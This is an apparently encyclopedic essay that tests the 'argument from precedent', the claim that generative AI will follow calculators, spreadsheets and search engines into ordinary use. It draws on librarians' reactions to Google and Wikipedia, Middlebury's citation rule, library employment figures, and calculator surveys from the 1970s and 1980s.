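# Opposition to Search Engines, Calculators and Spreadsheets Compared with Opposition to Generative AI in Knowledge Work

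## The argument from precedent and the tools it compares

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or images on request. Most of it runs on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage. Since OpenAI released the best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022, people in many occupations have objected to using such software in their work. Others have answered them with the argument from precedent. They point out that teachers fought the pocket calculator and that search engines and spreadsheets also caused alarm, yet all three are now ordinary equipment and the harm that critics predicted never came. They expect generative AI to follow the same course.

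Journalists and academics were making the argument from precedent within months of ChatGPT's release. Goforth collected examples from the press in *17 Quotes from Articles Comparing Generative AI to the Use of Calculators*. One listed slide rules, spellcheck and internet search engines as tools that teachers had banned to little effect. In November 2026, Schlott (2026) was still presenting history as a reassuring guide to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington.

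### How its supporters put it

*AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an April 2024 opinion article in Scientific American, gives an unusually complete version of the argument from precedent. Derrick Anderson, a senior vice president of the American Council on Education, wrote it with Ted Mitchell, the council's president and a former US under secretary of education, and Nicole Mayberry, a researcher at Arizona State University.

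They start from a survey that the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* ran in the mid-1970s. Of those who answered, mainly teachers and mathematicians, 72 percent opposed giving calculators to seventh graders (pupils of about twelve). Opponents worried that children would become dependent on calculators and lose their arithmetic skills. One professor asked what students would do "when the battery runs out". Mathematics teaching then broadened instead of collapsing, the authors say, and today's high school students understand graphing calculators and computers better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago. They see the same worry about dependence in complaints about ChatGPT and student essays, except that the feared breakdown is now a server failure. They conclude that the calculator's history in mathematics "serves as a blueprint" for generative AI across the whole curriculum, and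 write that "history supports this view".

That conclusion needs four separate claims, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Practitioners, the people whose work the tool changed, resisted it.
2. They later adopted it.
3. Their fears proved wrong.
4. Generative AI resembles the earlier tools in the respects that matter.

The Scientific American article supports these claims unevenly. It cites a survey and a quotation as evidence of resistance. Adoption hardly needs proof in the calculator's case, although the historian Everill (2025), in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, objects that people who argue this way draw on the tools that happened to survive. To show that the fears proved wrong, the article compares mathematics teaching now with mathematics teaching in the 1970s and finds the present better. It gives no test results, and schools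 changed in other ways over that half century. For the last claim, it shows mostly that the complaints sound alike. This is weak evidence, because two groups of critics can use the same words about very different machines, and one group can be right even if the other is wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared ChatGPT with the calculator and Google in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He said that mathematics teachers had called the calculator the end of their subject, and that schools then began teaching calculus. When Google appeared, he said, teachers panicked about memorising facts, and his own school briefly tried to ban it before people saw that they could expect more of students. "I think it's the same thing now with ChatGPT," he said. Much of this is hearsay. His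 grandmother told him the calculator story, which was about a grandfather he never met, and older children told him about the Google panic. Earlier in the same conversation, while discussing how cheap computer work had become, he said that he knew of no precedent for what was happening. The two remarks are in tension but do not quite contradict each other, because one was about cost and the other about schooling.

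Versions of the argument that use the spreadsheet usually don't mention resistance. Tim Harford, in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, and the analyst Benedict Evans, in Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their 'real' job in AI age* (2026), both observe that the number of accountants grew after the spreadsheet arrived, but neither describes accountants opposing it. Their point is about jobs, and Evans also gives the counterexample of automatic lifts, which eliminated lift operators altogether.

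A broader version of the argument predicts only that the opposition will lose. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* runs from a Venetian monk who denounced the printing press in the 1470s to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Neither stopped the technology, but the Luddites could still have been right about their own livelihoods. The same article describes how badly displaced workers fared in the early decades of industrialisation, while wages lagged behind profits. Citing the Luddites therefore supports a forecast that generative AI will spread, but does not show that it will be harmless. The article also acknowledges that AI could bring a longer and harsher disruption than industrialisation did.

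Some supporters make a more modest argument from precedent. Kristen Howard, a librarian at McGill University writing for the American Historical Association (2026), points out that students work problems by hand until they can recognise a wrong answer, and then their teachers require calculators. She wants history departments to treat generative AI the same way, with close reading first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related scholarly argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet rather than as a new species of mind, but by "normal" they do not mean that its effects are small. Critics reply that the comparison with calculators is too flattering. The University of Western Australia's *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (2025) includes the complaint that the comparison makes a tool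 of almost unlimited range sound harmless.

### The tools and their dates

The pocket calculator does arithmetic on numbers that the user chooses and enters. By Everill's account, it went on sale in Japan in 1970, and Hewlett-Packard transformed it with the HP-35 in 1972. Early models cost hundreds of dollars, but by 1976 some sold for $8. Graphing calculators, which draw the curve of an equation on a small screen, came later. In *Living in a Mathematical World*, the teachers Countryman and Wilson (1991) still described them as the newest technology. So "the calculator" in these arguments refers to at least two devices, spread over some twenty years. That may be why the *Scientific American* survey comes from the 1970s, while the College Board, which runs American university entrance tests, dated the "Great Calculator Panic" to the 1980s and 1990s when it republished Countryman and Wilson's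 article in 2023.

VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, went on sale on 17 October 1979. Dan Bricklin had the idea at Harvard Business School while watching a lecturer change one figure on a blackboard and then rewrite every figure that depended on it. In VisiCalc, the user changed one figure and the program recalculated the rest. Bricklin wrote a prototype in spring 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software*, and that autumn he and his friend Bob Frankston began building the product for the Apple II, an early personal computer. Lotus 1-2-3 displaced VisiCalc within a few years, and Microsoft's Excel was a challenger by 1988.

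Web search engines spread in the 1990s, and Google dates from 1998. The user types a few words and gets a ranked list of pages that other people have written. This makes finding a page quick, but the user still has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, writes an answer instead of pointing to one. In its first years it mostly replied to one request at a time, and as late as July 2025 Altman told the Federal Reserve conference that AI systems could not yet manage tasks as long as the ones people can. That began to change in 2025 and 2026 with AI agents, which are generative AI systems that carry out a task of several steps by themselves, using other software. Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) recorded that one agent, Claude Cowork from the AI company Anthropic, was on the market by early February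 2026 and could do legal work among other things. Most of the well-known comparisons with the calculator date from 2023 and 2024, so they were made with chatbots in mind. Even where they were fair then, they may not apply to a system that takes over the whole task.

### Who resists, and who adopts

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, judgement or text, such as librarianship, teaching, accounting, law, research or programming. A practitioner is someone who does the work that a tool changes, which includes teachers but not pupils. The calculator is an odd precedent for office work because the teachers who worried about it were concerned mainly with what children would fail to learn. A translator or junior lawyer who objects to generative AI may be worried about their own skill and pay.

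Resistance means refusing, restricting, delaying or publicly opposing a tool. Doubt alone does not count, because the term would then apply to nearly everyone. Countryman and Wilson, for example, resisted calculators years before their article by barring them from some classes and from parts of some tests. They lifted these restrictions partly because students had begun to wear calculators on their wrists, and by 1991 they wanted every student to use one.

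Such a story often ends in restricted adoption, where a tool is in general use but lasting rules limit where people may use it. Howard's hand-work-first courses are an example. Everill notes another, in which examination halls admit a graphing calculator designed in 2004, specifically to keep out the internet and AI. Classifying tools only as "adopted" or "rejected" would count these cases as adopted and miss that the critics got part of what they asked for.

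Accounts of the past also tend to merge practitioners with their managers and the general public, though the three groups can want different things. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, points out that when managers force a tool on their staff, it is the managers who decide to adopt it. A firm that buys ten thousand licences has adopted generative AI, whatever its employees think. Howard describes university historians who feel that administrators are pressing them to take up AI uncritically. The public's interest is mostly in price. Transformer observes that if AI leaves fewer openings for junior lawyers, most people will see cheaper legal help. The fears may therefore prove right for practitioners but wrong for clients, so a supporter of the argument from precedent has to specify whose fears are at issue.

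The people making the comparison also belong to different groups. Altman sells the product. Two of the three *Scientific American* authors hold senior posts in an association that represents universities. The comparison also appeals to people other than managers and vendors. In *Education Week* (2023), a mathematics teacher who had learned with graphing calculators in 1992 drew it from experience and described three decades of mostly productive struggle to fit the devices into lessons.

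### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents of the time, such as newspaper reports, professional journals and letters, show what people said and the reasons they gave, but not how many agreed. The professor with the flat battery is a single example, and writers have an obvious motive for repeating his story. A lack of recorded objections is also hard to interpret. Harford remarks in his BBC piece that the histories of accountancy he has read do not mention VisiCalc or Excel. Perhaps no accountant objected, or historians did not look for objections. Recollections like Altman's are even weaker evidence, since the people telling them already know what happened.

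Sales and employment records show what happened but not why. Harford reports that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. Evans, in Semafor, says the number of accountants rose by 60 percent in the decade after the spreadsheet appeared. Fortune (2026) quoted a version in which about a million bookkeeping jobs were lost and 1.5 million financial analyst jobs were gained. The figures differ because they cover different occupations and probably different years. Even a perfect count would not show whether any of the clerks became accountants, or how much of the change the spreadsheet caused in an economy that was growing and changing for many other reasons.

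In the *Mathematics Teacher* survey, 72 percent of respondents opposed equipping seventh graders with calculators, at a time when a school might hope for one per student at best. This is weak evidence of what they thought about older students, or of what the same teachers thought ten years later. It is also only indirect evidence of resistance, since a teacher could tick "no" and do nothing more.

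Randomised experiments are the best guide to cause because assigning people by chance to use a tool or go without it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else. Their usual weakness is that they are short. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The calculator analogy* (2026) that most studies of language models in education were brief, often lasting only weeks, and did not test the students again later. Such studies can show whether a tool improves essays or lowers exam scores, but not what happens to people who never learn to write without help.

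One test may have 100 marks and another 40, so researchers compare experiments using the effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The spread is normally the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Suppose students taught with calculators average 74 marks, the others average 70, and the spread is 10. The effect size is (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average calculator student scores higher than about 66 percent of the other group.

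A meta-analysis combines many such studies statistically. In a second invented experiment, 300 students take a 40-mark test. The calculator group averages 21, the others 22, and the spread is 5, so the effect size is −0.2. Larger studies deserve more weight, so a simple meta-analysis would multiply each effect by its number of students and divide by the total: (100 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.2) / 400 = −0.05. That is close to zero, although both experiments found an effect. If the first calculator group had kept their calculators during the test and the second had not, the average would hide the most useful finding, that scores were higher only when students could use calculators in the test. Averaging could hide the same kind of difference in real research on calculators, where Voinea and colleagues report that results depend heavily on whether students may use the device in the test as well as in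 the lessons.

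## What librarians wrote about search engines and Wikipedia

Reference librarians used to spend much of the day answering other people's questions, and they knew which index or handbook to consult. Search engines did a rough version of the same job for free. Liss, a librarian for three decades, has collected press articles from 1995 in which reporters called Yahoo and Lycos, two early search services, "computerized librarians". Librarians are a closer precedent for today's office workers than mathematics teachers are, because search engines did part of the librarians' own job.

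### Quick to take up the internet, slow to take search seriously

*Defining What We Do-All Over Again* (Nelson and Irwin, 2014) is the most systematic study of how librarians reacted. Nelson, a management professor, and Irwin, a former librarian, analysed 199 articles about the internet written by and for American librarians over 22 years. They studied occupational identity, meaning how members of an occupation see themselves and which tasks they regard as theirs. They divide this history into four stages.

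Librarians at first dismissed search engines, seeing search "as something that wasn't going to spread and be widely used", according to Nelson in the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013). When it did spread, they distinguished their work from it, arguing that a search engine would do for simple questions but that anything harder needed a librarian to interpret the results. Next they tried to capture search by offering their expertise to the companies building search engines, but the companies developed them in their own way. *Learning to Love the Internet*, a shorter account from the University of Oregon, gives more attention to how librarians taught and promoted search tools in these years. Finally, librarians redefined their own role. They worked on search tools for scholars, which the university says included Google Scholar,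 Google's search engine for academic literature. They also stopped thinking of themselves as the person with the best answer and began to see their job as connecting people with useful material and helping them interpret it.

Nelson and Irwin call librarians' response to web search a "paradox of expertise". Librarians had taken up the internet quickly, and many were already building online databases of their collections with search functions that Irwin told the University of Oregon were "very similar to what search engines aimed to develop". They ought to have been among the first to see what web search could become, but they discounted it because it duplicated a task they regarded as central to their occupation and believed they did better.

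This fits the argument from precedent badly, because critics of a new tool are usually said to expect too much harm from it, while librarians in the dismissive stage expected too little effect of any kind. Their dismissal also doesn't count as resistance, since someone who thinks search engines will stay a niche has no reason to fight them. Other librarians were afraid. Davis, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Academic Libraries*, recalls that many colleagues saw Google's arrival as "a direct threat to the very existence of libraries". She is a university librarian looking back over twenty years, partly on private conversations. Her memory and the journal articles may both be accurate, because the dismissal dates from the early 1990s and Google from 1998.

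### What they told one another, and their students

Journal articles come from the minority of librarians who publish. In *Using Early Responses to Wikipedia and Google to Consider ChatGPT*, Hurley (2024), a librarian at the University of New Mexico, used less formal records. He searched the public archives of three email discussion lists on library teaching, one of which had nearly 3,000 subscribers when it closed in 2002. He added blogs, Twitter posts and a sample of professional articles, stopping at the end of 2010. That cutoff is late for early reactions to Google, but Wikipedia started only in 2001 and took years to become dominant.

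Some of the complaints predate both search engines and Wikipedia. In 1992 one writer observed that technology was letting people find and use information "without the help of a librarian". In 1995 another complained that students changed their topics to suit whatever articles the library had in full on CD-ROM. Librarians were already worried that people would choose convenience over quality, and their own libraries had bought the convenient products.

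Hurley sorts the ways in which librarians taught Google and Wikipedia into rejecting, reinforcing and revolutionising.

Librarians who rejected search engines and Wikipedia told students to stay away from them. "We discourage students from searching the Internet, period," one librarian wrote. Others put up signs against Wikipedia, or had a group of students using books or databases race a group using Google. In a popular exercise, students compared a Wikipedia entry with a scholarly article to expose the entry's faults. This backfired at least once, when a student who was an experienced Wikipedia contributor corrected the entry before most of his classmates had looked at it. Some librarians rejected the tools for practical reasons. One argued in 2008 that colleagues who wanted to teach people to evaluate Wikipedia had forgotten how little time and staff a library has in an ordinary week.

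Librarians who took the reinforcing approach fitted the new tools into old lessons. They replaced tabloid newspapers with hoax websites as practice material for judging sources. They also used students' interest in Google to teach Boolean searching, which combines terms with AND, OR and NOT and works in scholarly databases too. One lesson compared errors in keyword searching with errors in human cataloguing, such as the subject heading "siblings" on an article about the Righteous Brothers, a pop duo who were not related.

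Revolutionising meant doing something that older sources did not allow. Librarians showed students Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over what an entry should contain, or had them edit entries and so take a small part in scholarship. A few teachers used editing for the opposite purpose, having students plant errors to prove that nobody should trust Wikipedia.

The lists also carried what Hurley calls parables, in which a student relies on Google or Wikipedia, an instructor rejects the work, and the student gratefully returns to the librarian. Two researchers who read ten months of posts from 2008 found that they often cast Wikipedia as "evil". The librarians were plainly worried about their own standing as well as their students' sources.

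Hurley acknowledges that he counted nothing and chose reactions that he thought would help librarians think about ChatGPT. The archives survive largely by luck. A program that saves web pages by following links may preserve a circle of blogs that agree with one another and miss those that disagreed. He suspects that internet enthusiasts are overrepresented because they were online. He knows about the signs against Wikipedia from a magazine article, and never found a librarian explaining why she had put one up. His examples show that some librarians resisted the tools, but not what share of the profession did.

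### Michael Gorman against Google

The best-known critic was Michael Gorman, who ran the library at California State University, Fresno, and was about to become president of the American Library Association. When Google announced in December 2004 that it would scan the books of several major libraries, he attacked the plan in the Los Angeles Times. Open Access News' *Google's library project and serious research* (2004) reproduces a long extract from his article.

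Gorman distinguished information from recorded knowledge. Information meant facts, quotations and short texts that a reader can use out of context. Recorded knowledge was the cumulative exposition in a scholarly book, where page 142 makes sense only to someone who has read the 141 pages before it. Under this distinction, a search engine that returns a snippet of page 142 can supply information but not recorded knowledge. Gorman was happy for Google to digitise dictionaries, encyclopedias and unique manuscripts, but he called databases of whole scholarly books "expensive exercises in futility".

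The journalist Kevin Drum answered him the same day, in Washington Monthly's *Google and the Human Spirit* (2004). Drum accepted that information is not knowledge, but said that he already browsed library books, looked into chapters and took notes rather than reading from cover to cover, and that a searchable library would let him do this on a vastly greater scale. Drum's readers were ruder, and a blog post, *Google, Gorman, the Blogerati, Rosenzweig, and Litwin* (2004), preserves some of their 139 comments, including a prediction that a graduate student would replace "this crusty librarian".

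Gorman responded in Library Journal with *Revenge of the Blog People!*, where he described bloggers as "the unpublishable" and said that Google gives the searcher "heaps of irrelevance in nanoseconds". He denied being worried about librarians' jobs. He thought some of Google's money would do more good if it paid for books and librarians for California's children.

Gorman made a more technical charge in another magazine, writing that Google was "utterly lacking both recall and precision" (quoted in Crawford, 2005, *Google and Gorman*). These are standard measures of a search. Recall is the share of all the relevant items that the search finds, and precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. If a library has 50 books on a subject and a search returns 200 books, 40 of them on that subject, recall is 40/50, or 80 percent, and precision is 40/200, or 20 percent. Cataloguers try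 to raise both by giving every book headings from a fixed list, so that one term finds everything on a subject whatever words the books use.

Neither measure takes account of order. A reader who looks only at the first ten results does not much care about the other 190, as long as the best ones come first. Google's advance was to rank pages by the links to them from other pages. Gorman said that the hits came "in no very useful order", but millions of users evidently disagreed.

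Crawford had written a book with Gorman but still thought Gorman had gone too far. He agreed that for many purposes plain text searching is worse than searching a proper catalogue. But he said that even if a search found a baffling paragraph on page 154 of a physics book, he would at least learn the book's title, which could lead him to easier books on the same shelf. He also pointed out that Gorman had been a leader in bringing technology into academic libraries, so it was silly of some bloggers to call him a "Luddite".

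Librarians took every side of the dispute, so Gorman's views do not represent the whole profession. Crawford describes some librarians who thought Google's scanning meant the end of libraries and some who seemed to welcome that. Many of those who denounced Gorman were librarians with blogs. One of them agreed with almost everything he had said about Google and objected only to what he had said about blogging.

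### Middlebury's rule on Wikipedia

Historians, not librarians, made the most famous rule against Wikipedia. Early in 2007, the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont voted that students could no longer cite it in academic work. About half a dozen students of Neil Waters, who taught Japanese history there, had stated that the Jesuits supported the Shimabara Rebellion, a seventeenth-century uprising, although the few Jesuits then in Japan were in hiding. The Tech's *Wikipedia Citations Banned at Middlebury* (2007) reported that the students got the claim from Wikipedia while cramming for an exam, whereas The Middlebury Campus' *Academic jury still out on Wikipedia* (2011) reported that it appeared in six final papers.

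Students could still read Wikipedia. Don Wyatt, the department's chairman, told Inside Higher Ed that the department had discussed and rejected a complete ban, because many entries had good bibliographies and because students would ignore it. He said he was not in the business of "promulgating unenforceable edicts". Waters told the Associated Press, in a story the Sun Journal carried, that he used Wikipedia himself. Even Wikipedia's spokeswoman called the rule sensible, since university students should not normally be citing an encyclopedia.

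The college librarians Inside Higher Ed interviewed were less keen on rules than the historians. Steven Bell of Temple University sympathised with Middlebury but wanted students to learn to check entries against other sources. Lisa Hinchliffe of the University of Illinois saw a bad footnote as a chance to teach.

The outcome was restricted adoption. The department had ordered that the rule appear on every syllabus, but four years later a history student told The Middlebury Campus that he had never seen it on one. He thought teachers assumed everybody knew it. Waters said that the history entries had improved, although he still often found mistakes in his own field. Jason Mittell, a colleague in media studies, replied that printed books contain errors too, and that software and volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia. In less than five years, the story of the rule had also become exaggerated.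 Waters complained that he had received hate mail as "the dinosaur trying to kill Wikipedia", when he had only proposed a rule about footnotes.

### How the objections fared

Librarians raised four kinds of objections: that the new sources were poor, that people would lose skills, that a company would gain too much control, and that librarians would lose their role.

Early critics were partly right about the quality of sources in the tools of their time. They said that Google searched little beyond the text of free websites. As Hurley notes, it now covers books, scholarly articles and much else that it once missed, so many of their remarks are out of date rather than wrong. Even in 2007, Wikipedia was more accurate than its reputation suggested. The historian Roy Rosenzweig, who had examined it for The Journal of American History, told Inside Higher Ed that many entries were at least as accurate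 as those in traditional encyclopedias. The biographies were generally good, he said, but the coverage of broad themes was much weaker. The narrower objection that students should not rest an argument on an encyclopedia remains fully valid. Alan Liu, an English professor in California, had adopted a policy on this after reading a paper on structuralism and deconstruction that cited only Wikipedia.

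Loss of skill is harder to judge. In a 2008 report for the British Library and JISC, a British body concerned with technology in universities, a team at University College London examined people born after 1993. An edited version appeared as *The Google generation*. The team combined earlier research and survey data with logs of what users did online. They found that young people relied heavily on search engines, viewed pages more than they read them, and lacked the critical skills to assess what they found. The College of Charleston Libraries' *Research says "Google Generation" is Myth* reported the findings with the line "Librarians Are Needed After All".

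But a lack of skill does not necessarily mean that skill was lost. Research Information's *Research study shows 'Google Generation' is a myth* reported that the team also found impatience in searching to be normal in every age group, so it is not peculiar to people who grew up with Google, although Google might have made everyone impatient. It is also unclear how well earlier students judged sources. Hinchliffe said that they had learned when to use an encyclopedia, but had far fewer sources to choose from. According to Hurley, librarians in the early 1990s were still debating whether it was their job to teach people to evaluate sources. Psychologists have since run experiments on search and memory, which are better evidence on whether skills were lost than anything librarians wrote.

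The warnings about commercial control have held up best. Crawford lists librarians who feared that Google's scanning would commercialise libraries, take away readers' privacy and make the company a gatekeeper to knowledge. He thought these fears exaggerated, and pointed out that the libraries would get digital copies to keep. Others later regretted the deal. Dempsey's *QOTD Google books* quotes Peter Brantley, director of the Digital Library Federation, who wrote that "we poisoned our hand before we played it". Google had approached the libraries one by one, and the libraries had not consulted each other. In a 2009 essay reposted as *Books 'R' Google*, the historian Robert Darnton warned that businesses like Google see libraries as "potential assets".

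According to Hurley, publishers and even libraries that might once have kept Google out of their catalogues now want it to index them, because that is where people look. Google also adjusts its results to the user's past searches and location. The company gained the position that critics feared, though this does not prove that readers are worse off. Supporters of the argument from precedent tend to remember other objections. In Sam Altman's story about Google, for example, teachers worried about memorising facts.

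### What became of librarians' work

Librarians' fear of losing their role is the one they share most directly with people who now object to generative AI. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL), whose members are large research libraries, mostly at universities, published the figures below, which can be used to test that fear. Each figure is a median, so half the libraries reporting had more and half had less.

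| Per library | 1991 | 1996 | 1998 | 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference questions | 125,103 | 155,336 | 132,850 | 89,150 | 55,416 |
| People attending library classes | 7,137 | 8,410 | 9,462 | 12,516 | 14,958 |
| Items borrowed from other libraries | 10,397 | 15,278 | 17,656 | 22,146 | 28,187 |
| Total staff | 271 | 264 | 273 | 277 | 249 |
| Students | 18,290 | 18,320 | 18,335 | 21,132 | 23,303 |

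Between 1998 and 2009 the number of reference questions fell by 58 percent while the number of students rose by 27 percent, so questions per student dropped from roughly seven to between two and three. The number of questions had peaked in 1996 and had already fallen by 14 percent by 1998, the year Google launched. Google therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may well have sped it up.

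From 1998 to 2003, reference questions fell by a third, but the median library gained four staff. In 2009, at the end of a recession year, it had only 9 percent fewer staff than in 1998. Over the same eleven years, attendance at library classes rose by 58 percent. This agrees with Nelson and Irwin's account of librarians who stopped supplying answers and started teaching others to look for them. The same trends continued until 2011, according to ARL's *Research Library Trends* (2012).

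The count of questions probably exaggerates the loss of work. A request for directions to the photocopier and an hour's help with a thesis may each count as one question, and ARL itself warned that people who still came to the desk often needed more help than before. Some of the work had also moved online or into academic departments. The count also comes from large research libraries, which are not typical. Applegate's *Whose Decline?* used national data on American academic libraries for 2002 and 2004. It also found fewer questions per library and per student, but the number per librarian had risen at universities that mainly award master's degrees.

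The United States had about 152,000 librarian jobs in 1998. Torpey, a government economist, gives 138,200 for 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Librarians and Library Media Specialists* gives 142,300 for 2025. The 2025 figure is about 6 percent lower than the 1998 figure, although the country had many more jobs overall by then. The decline may be larger, because the 2025 figure also includes media collections specialists.

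Official forecasts of librarian jobs were too optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected librarian jobs in business services to grow 87 percent between 1998 and 2008 because it thought the information age would need information experts. Torpey's article cited a projection of 150,600 librarian jobs by 2026, but in 2025 there were over 8,000 fewer than that. The bureau now expects librarian jobs to grow 3 percent by 2035, the same as for all occupations. It lists helping people evaluate search results among a librarian's ordinary duties.

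So the people who predicted the end of libraries were wrong. IMLS (2026), the federal agency for museums and libraries, reports that lending of physical items grew in 2023 and that electronic lending had risen 84 percent since 2018. But a librarian in 1998 who feared that people would stop bringing their questions to the desk was largely right, at least in the big research libraries. The occupation survived because librarians had other work and found more. These totals don't show whether the librarians who were best at answering questions were happy to do other work instead, or whether they stayed.

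### Scholars who raised no objection

Literary scholars also had good reason to worry about search, but they hardly discussed it. In *Theorizing Research Practices We Forgot to Theorize Twenty Years Ago*, Underwood (2014) recalls that he began his dissertation just before databases of complete historical texts became available, and felt that he was finishing it "in a different world". Scholars had previously traced a theme by following earlier scholars' citations, and twenty examples made a respectable case, but a search of a database containing millions of sentences can turn up twenty examples of anything.

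Underwood gives the example of a scholar who suspects that blushes stand for moral consciousness in nineteenth-century poetry, and searches for poems containing both "blush" and "conscious". If there are too few, the scholar tries "blush" and "shame", and keeps changing the search until something works. Underwood compares this to repeating an experiment until it produces the desired result. Worse, a search engine ranks texts by how well they match the query, so it tends to hide explanations the searcher never thought of. When Underwood measured which word was most closely associated with "blush" across a large collection of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books, it was "artless", not "shame".

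He concludes that full-text search "should have been controversial twenty years ago". It was not, partly because a search engine was usually the only way into a large digital collection, and partly because scholars rarely describe in print how they found their sources, so nobody had to defend the method. This is one scholar's account of his own field, and he thinks that historians, who rely more on unpublished documents, may have changed less.

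Nelson and Irwin's work suggests that librarians also objected more than literary scholars did because they regarded finding things as their own job. Literary scholars saw their job as interpretation, which search did not appear to affect, even though it influenced which evidence they saw. If that is right, the amount of protest against a tool depends largely on whose task it seems to take over, and is a poor guide to how much harm the tool can do.

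## How teachers and governments received the calculator

Mathematics teachers, unlike librarians, did not face a tool that could take over their work, so they argued mostly about how much arithmetic a child should know before using a calculator.

### What the 1974 poll asked

*Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), a collection for Canadian teachers from the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association, reprints in full the poll that the *Scientific American* article cites, from the October 1974 issue of the *Mathematics Teacher*. The journal's editors put seven statements to "a sample of teachers, mathematicians, and laymen". Seventy-two percent rejected the statement that schools should provide every seventh grader with an electronic calculator "for his personal use throughout secondary school".

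That proposal was expensive, because a calculator that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide still cost nearly $50 in 1974, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000). Some respondents objected to the price and to the cost of replacing stolen machines. Others wanted to wait until eighth or ninth grade, or until the student could calculate without help, and others feared dependence and lazy minds. The editors printed these comments without counting them, so it is unclear how many of the 72 percent objected to calculators themselves. They also didn't give the sample size, and they ended by asking readers whether the sample's opinions were typical.

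In the same poll, 96 percent agreed that calculators would allow more realistic problems and so motivate students. If everyone answered both questions, at least 68 percent of the sample both agreed with this and opposed a calculator for every seventh grader. These views are compatible, since a teacher could welcome problems with real prices and measurements and still think that twelve was too young for a calculator or that $50 was too much to pay for one.

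Two months later Rockwell International, which made calculators, invited Chicago-area teachers to a symposium, which is also reprinted in the Alberta collection. Max Bell of the University of Chicago told them he kept hearing a moral objection, that it was wrong for something as hard as arithmetic suddenly to become easy. He thought this might be the most difficult problem after cost. Bell had lent out 25 calculators to see whether they would survive in classrooms. One teacher told him she loved hers and had put it in the vault because she was afraid of losing it.

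Another speaker, the psychologist Joy Rogers, worried that schools would buy calculators and then forget them. Fifteen years earlier, she said, the words "language laboratory" in an application had been enough to win a federal grant, and now the laboratories were gathering mildew. She advised schools to buy calculators only if they were cheap enough for children to carry to the gym and the lunch room.

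### Why young children were the difficulty

The best explanation of the teachers' worry comes from a Scottish committee on mathematics teaching, whose paper is also in the Alberta collection. Pupils had used slide rules and logarithm tables for years, and neither had caused serious concern, though both spare the user a good deal of arithmetic. The committee thought this was because a child has to know a fair amount of mathematics before either is useful.

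To multiply 7 by 9 with logarithms, for example, a pupil looks up the logarithm of 7, which is 0.845, and that of 9, which is 0.954. The pupil adds them to get 1.799, then finds in the tables that 0.799 corresponds to 6.3. The 1 before the decimal point means multiplying by 10, which gives 63. It is easier to remember that 7 × 9 = 63. On a calculator, a child who has never learned the multiplication table gets 63 by pressing a few keys, and may see no reason to learn it.

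The committee described teachers' unease as "in inverse proportion to the age of the pupils". It wanted schools to encourage calculators for senior pupils and saw a very limited place for them in primary school. It thought it would be "quite disastrous" if a generation could not answer 5 + 7 or 8 × 6 from memory, but that it would not matter if people had only a general idea of how to divide 2,876.52 by 346.9 on paper.

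Surveys in the United States found much the same wish to delay. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) reports a large 1979 survey that put the same questions to parents, school board members, and educators from primary teachers to college staff.

| Share who agreed | Educators | Parents and board members |
|---|---|---|
| Schools should put more emphasis on calculators in the 1980s | 54% | 36% |
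| Pupils may use them to check answers | 93% | 89% |
| Pupils may use them for homework | 66% | 37% |
| Pupils may use them in tests | 50% | 22% |
| Pupils should learn pencil-and-paper methods first | 67% | 88% |

Educators disagreed about calculators. Among supervisors, who oversee teaching but do not teach, 85 percent wanted more emphasis on calculators, compared with about half of teachers. Parents were less enthusiastic than teachers, which contradicts the account that teachers fought the calculator and society overruled them, at least for 1979.

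The wording of a question could also change the result greatly. In a Florida study that Suydam describes, 13 percent of parents favoured "unrestricted" use of calculators in elementary school, while 83 percent favoured "regulated" use. Either figure alone would misrepresent these parents' views.

In interviews with 194 Missouri teachers, also from 1979, 84 percent said that calculators should be available to children in school, but only 35 percent had used them in mathematics classes. That share rose from 14 percent in the primary grades to 62 percent in senior high school. Yet senior high teachers were also the strictest about small children, with 89 percent thinking that children should master the four basic operations first, compared with 76 percent of primary teachers. Perhaps the senior high teachers were thinking of the pupils they would receive a few years later.

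Suydam complained that many people held their opinions despite the research, which had mostly found no harm to test scores. But much of the caution in these surveys was about children who had not yet learned arithmetic, and a study of older pupils could not have shown whether that caution was justified.

### The picket of April 1986

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the American association that publishes the *Mathematics Teacher*, supported calculators from the beginning. It encouraged their use in classrooms in 1974, when few classrooms had any. Its programme for the 1980s called on schools to take full advantage of calculators and computers in every grade, but said that much early teaching should still be done without them. In April 1986, at its annual conference in Washington, it adopted a policy of bringing the calculator into mathematics "at all levels".

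Rothman (1986), in *Math*, a news report for *Education Week*, described the now famous protest, in which "a small group of teachers" picketed outside the conference hotel with signs such as "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". The teachers said that calculators could weaken young students' mathematical education. The report covers the picket in a few sentences near the end and is mostly about whether the curriculum should change at all.

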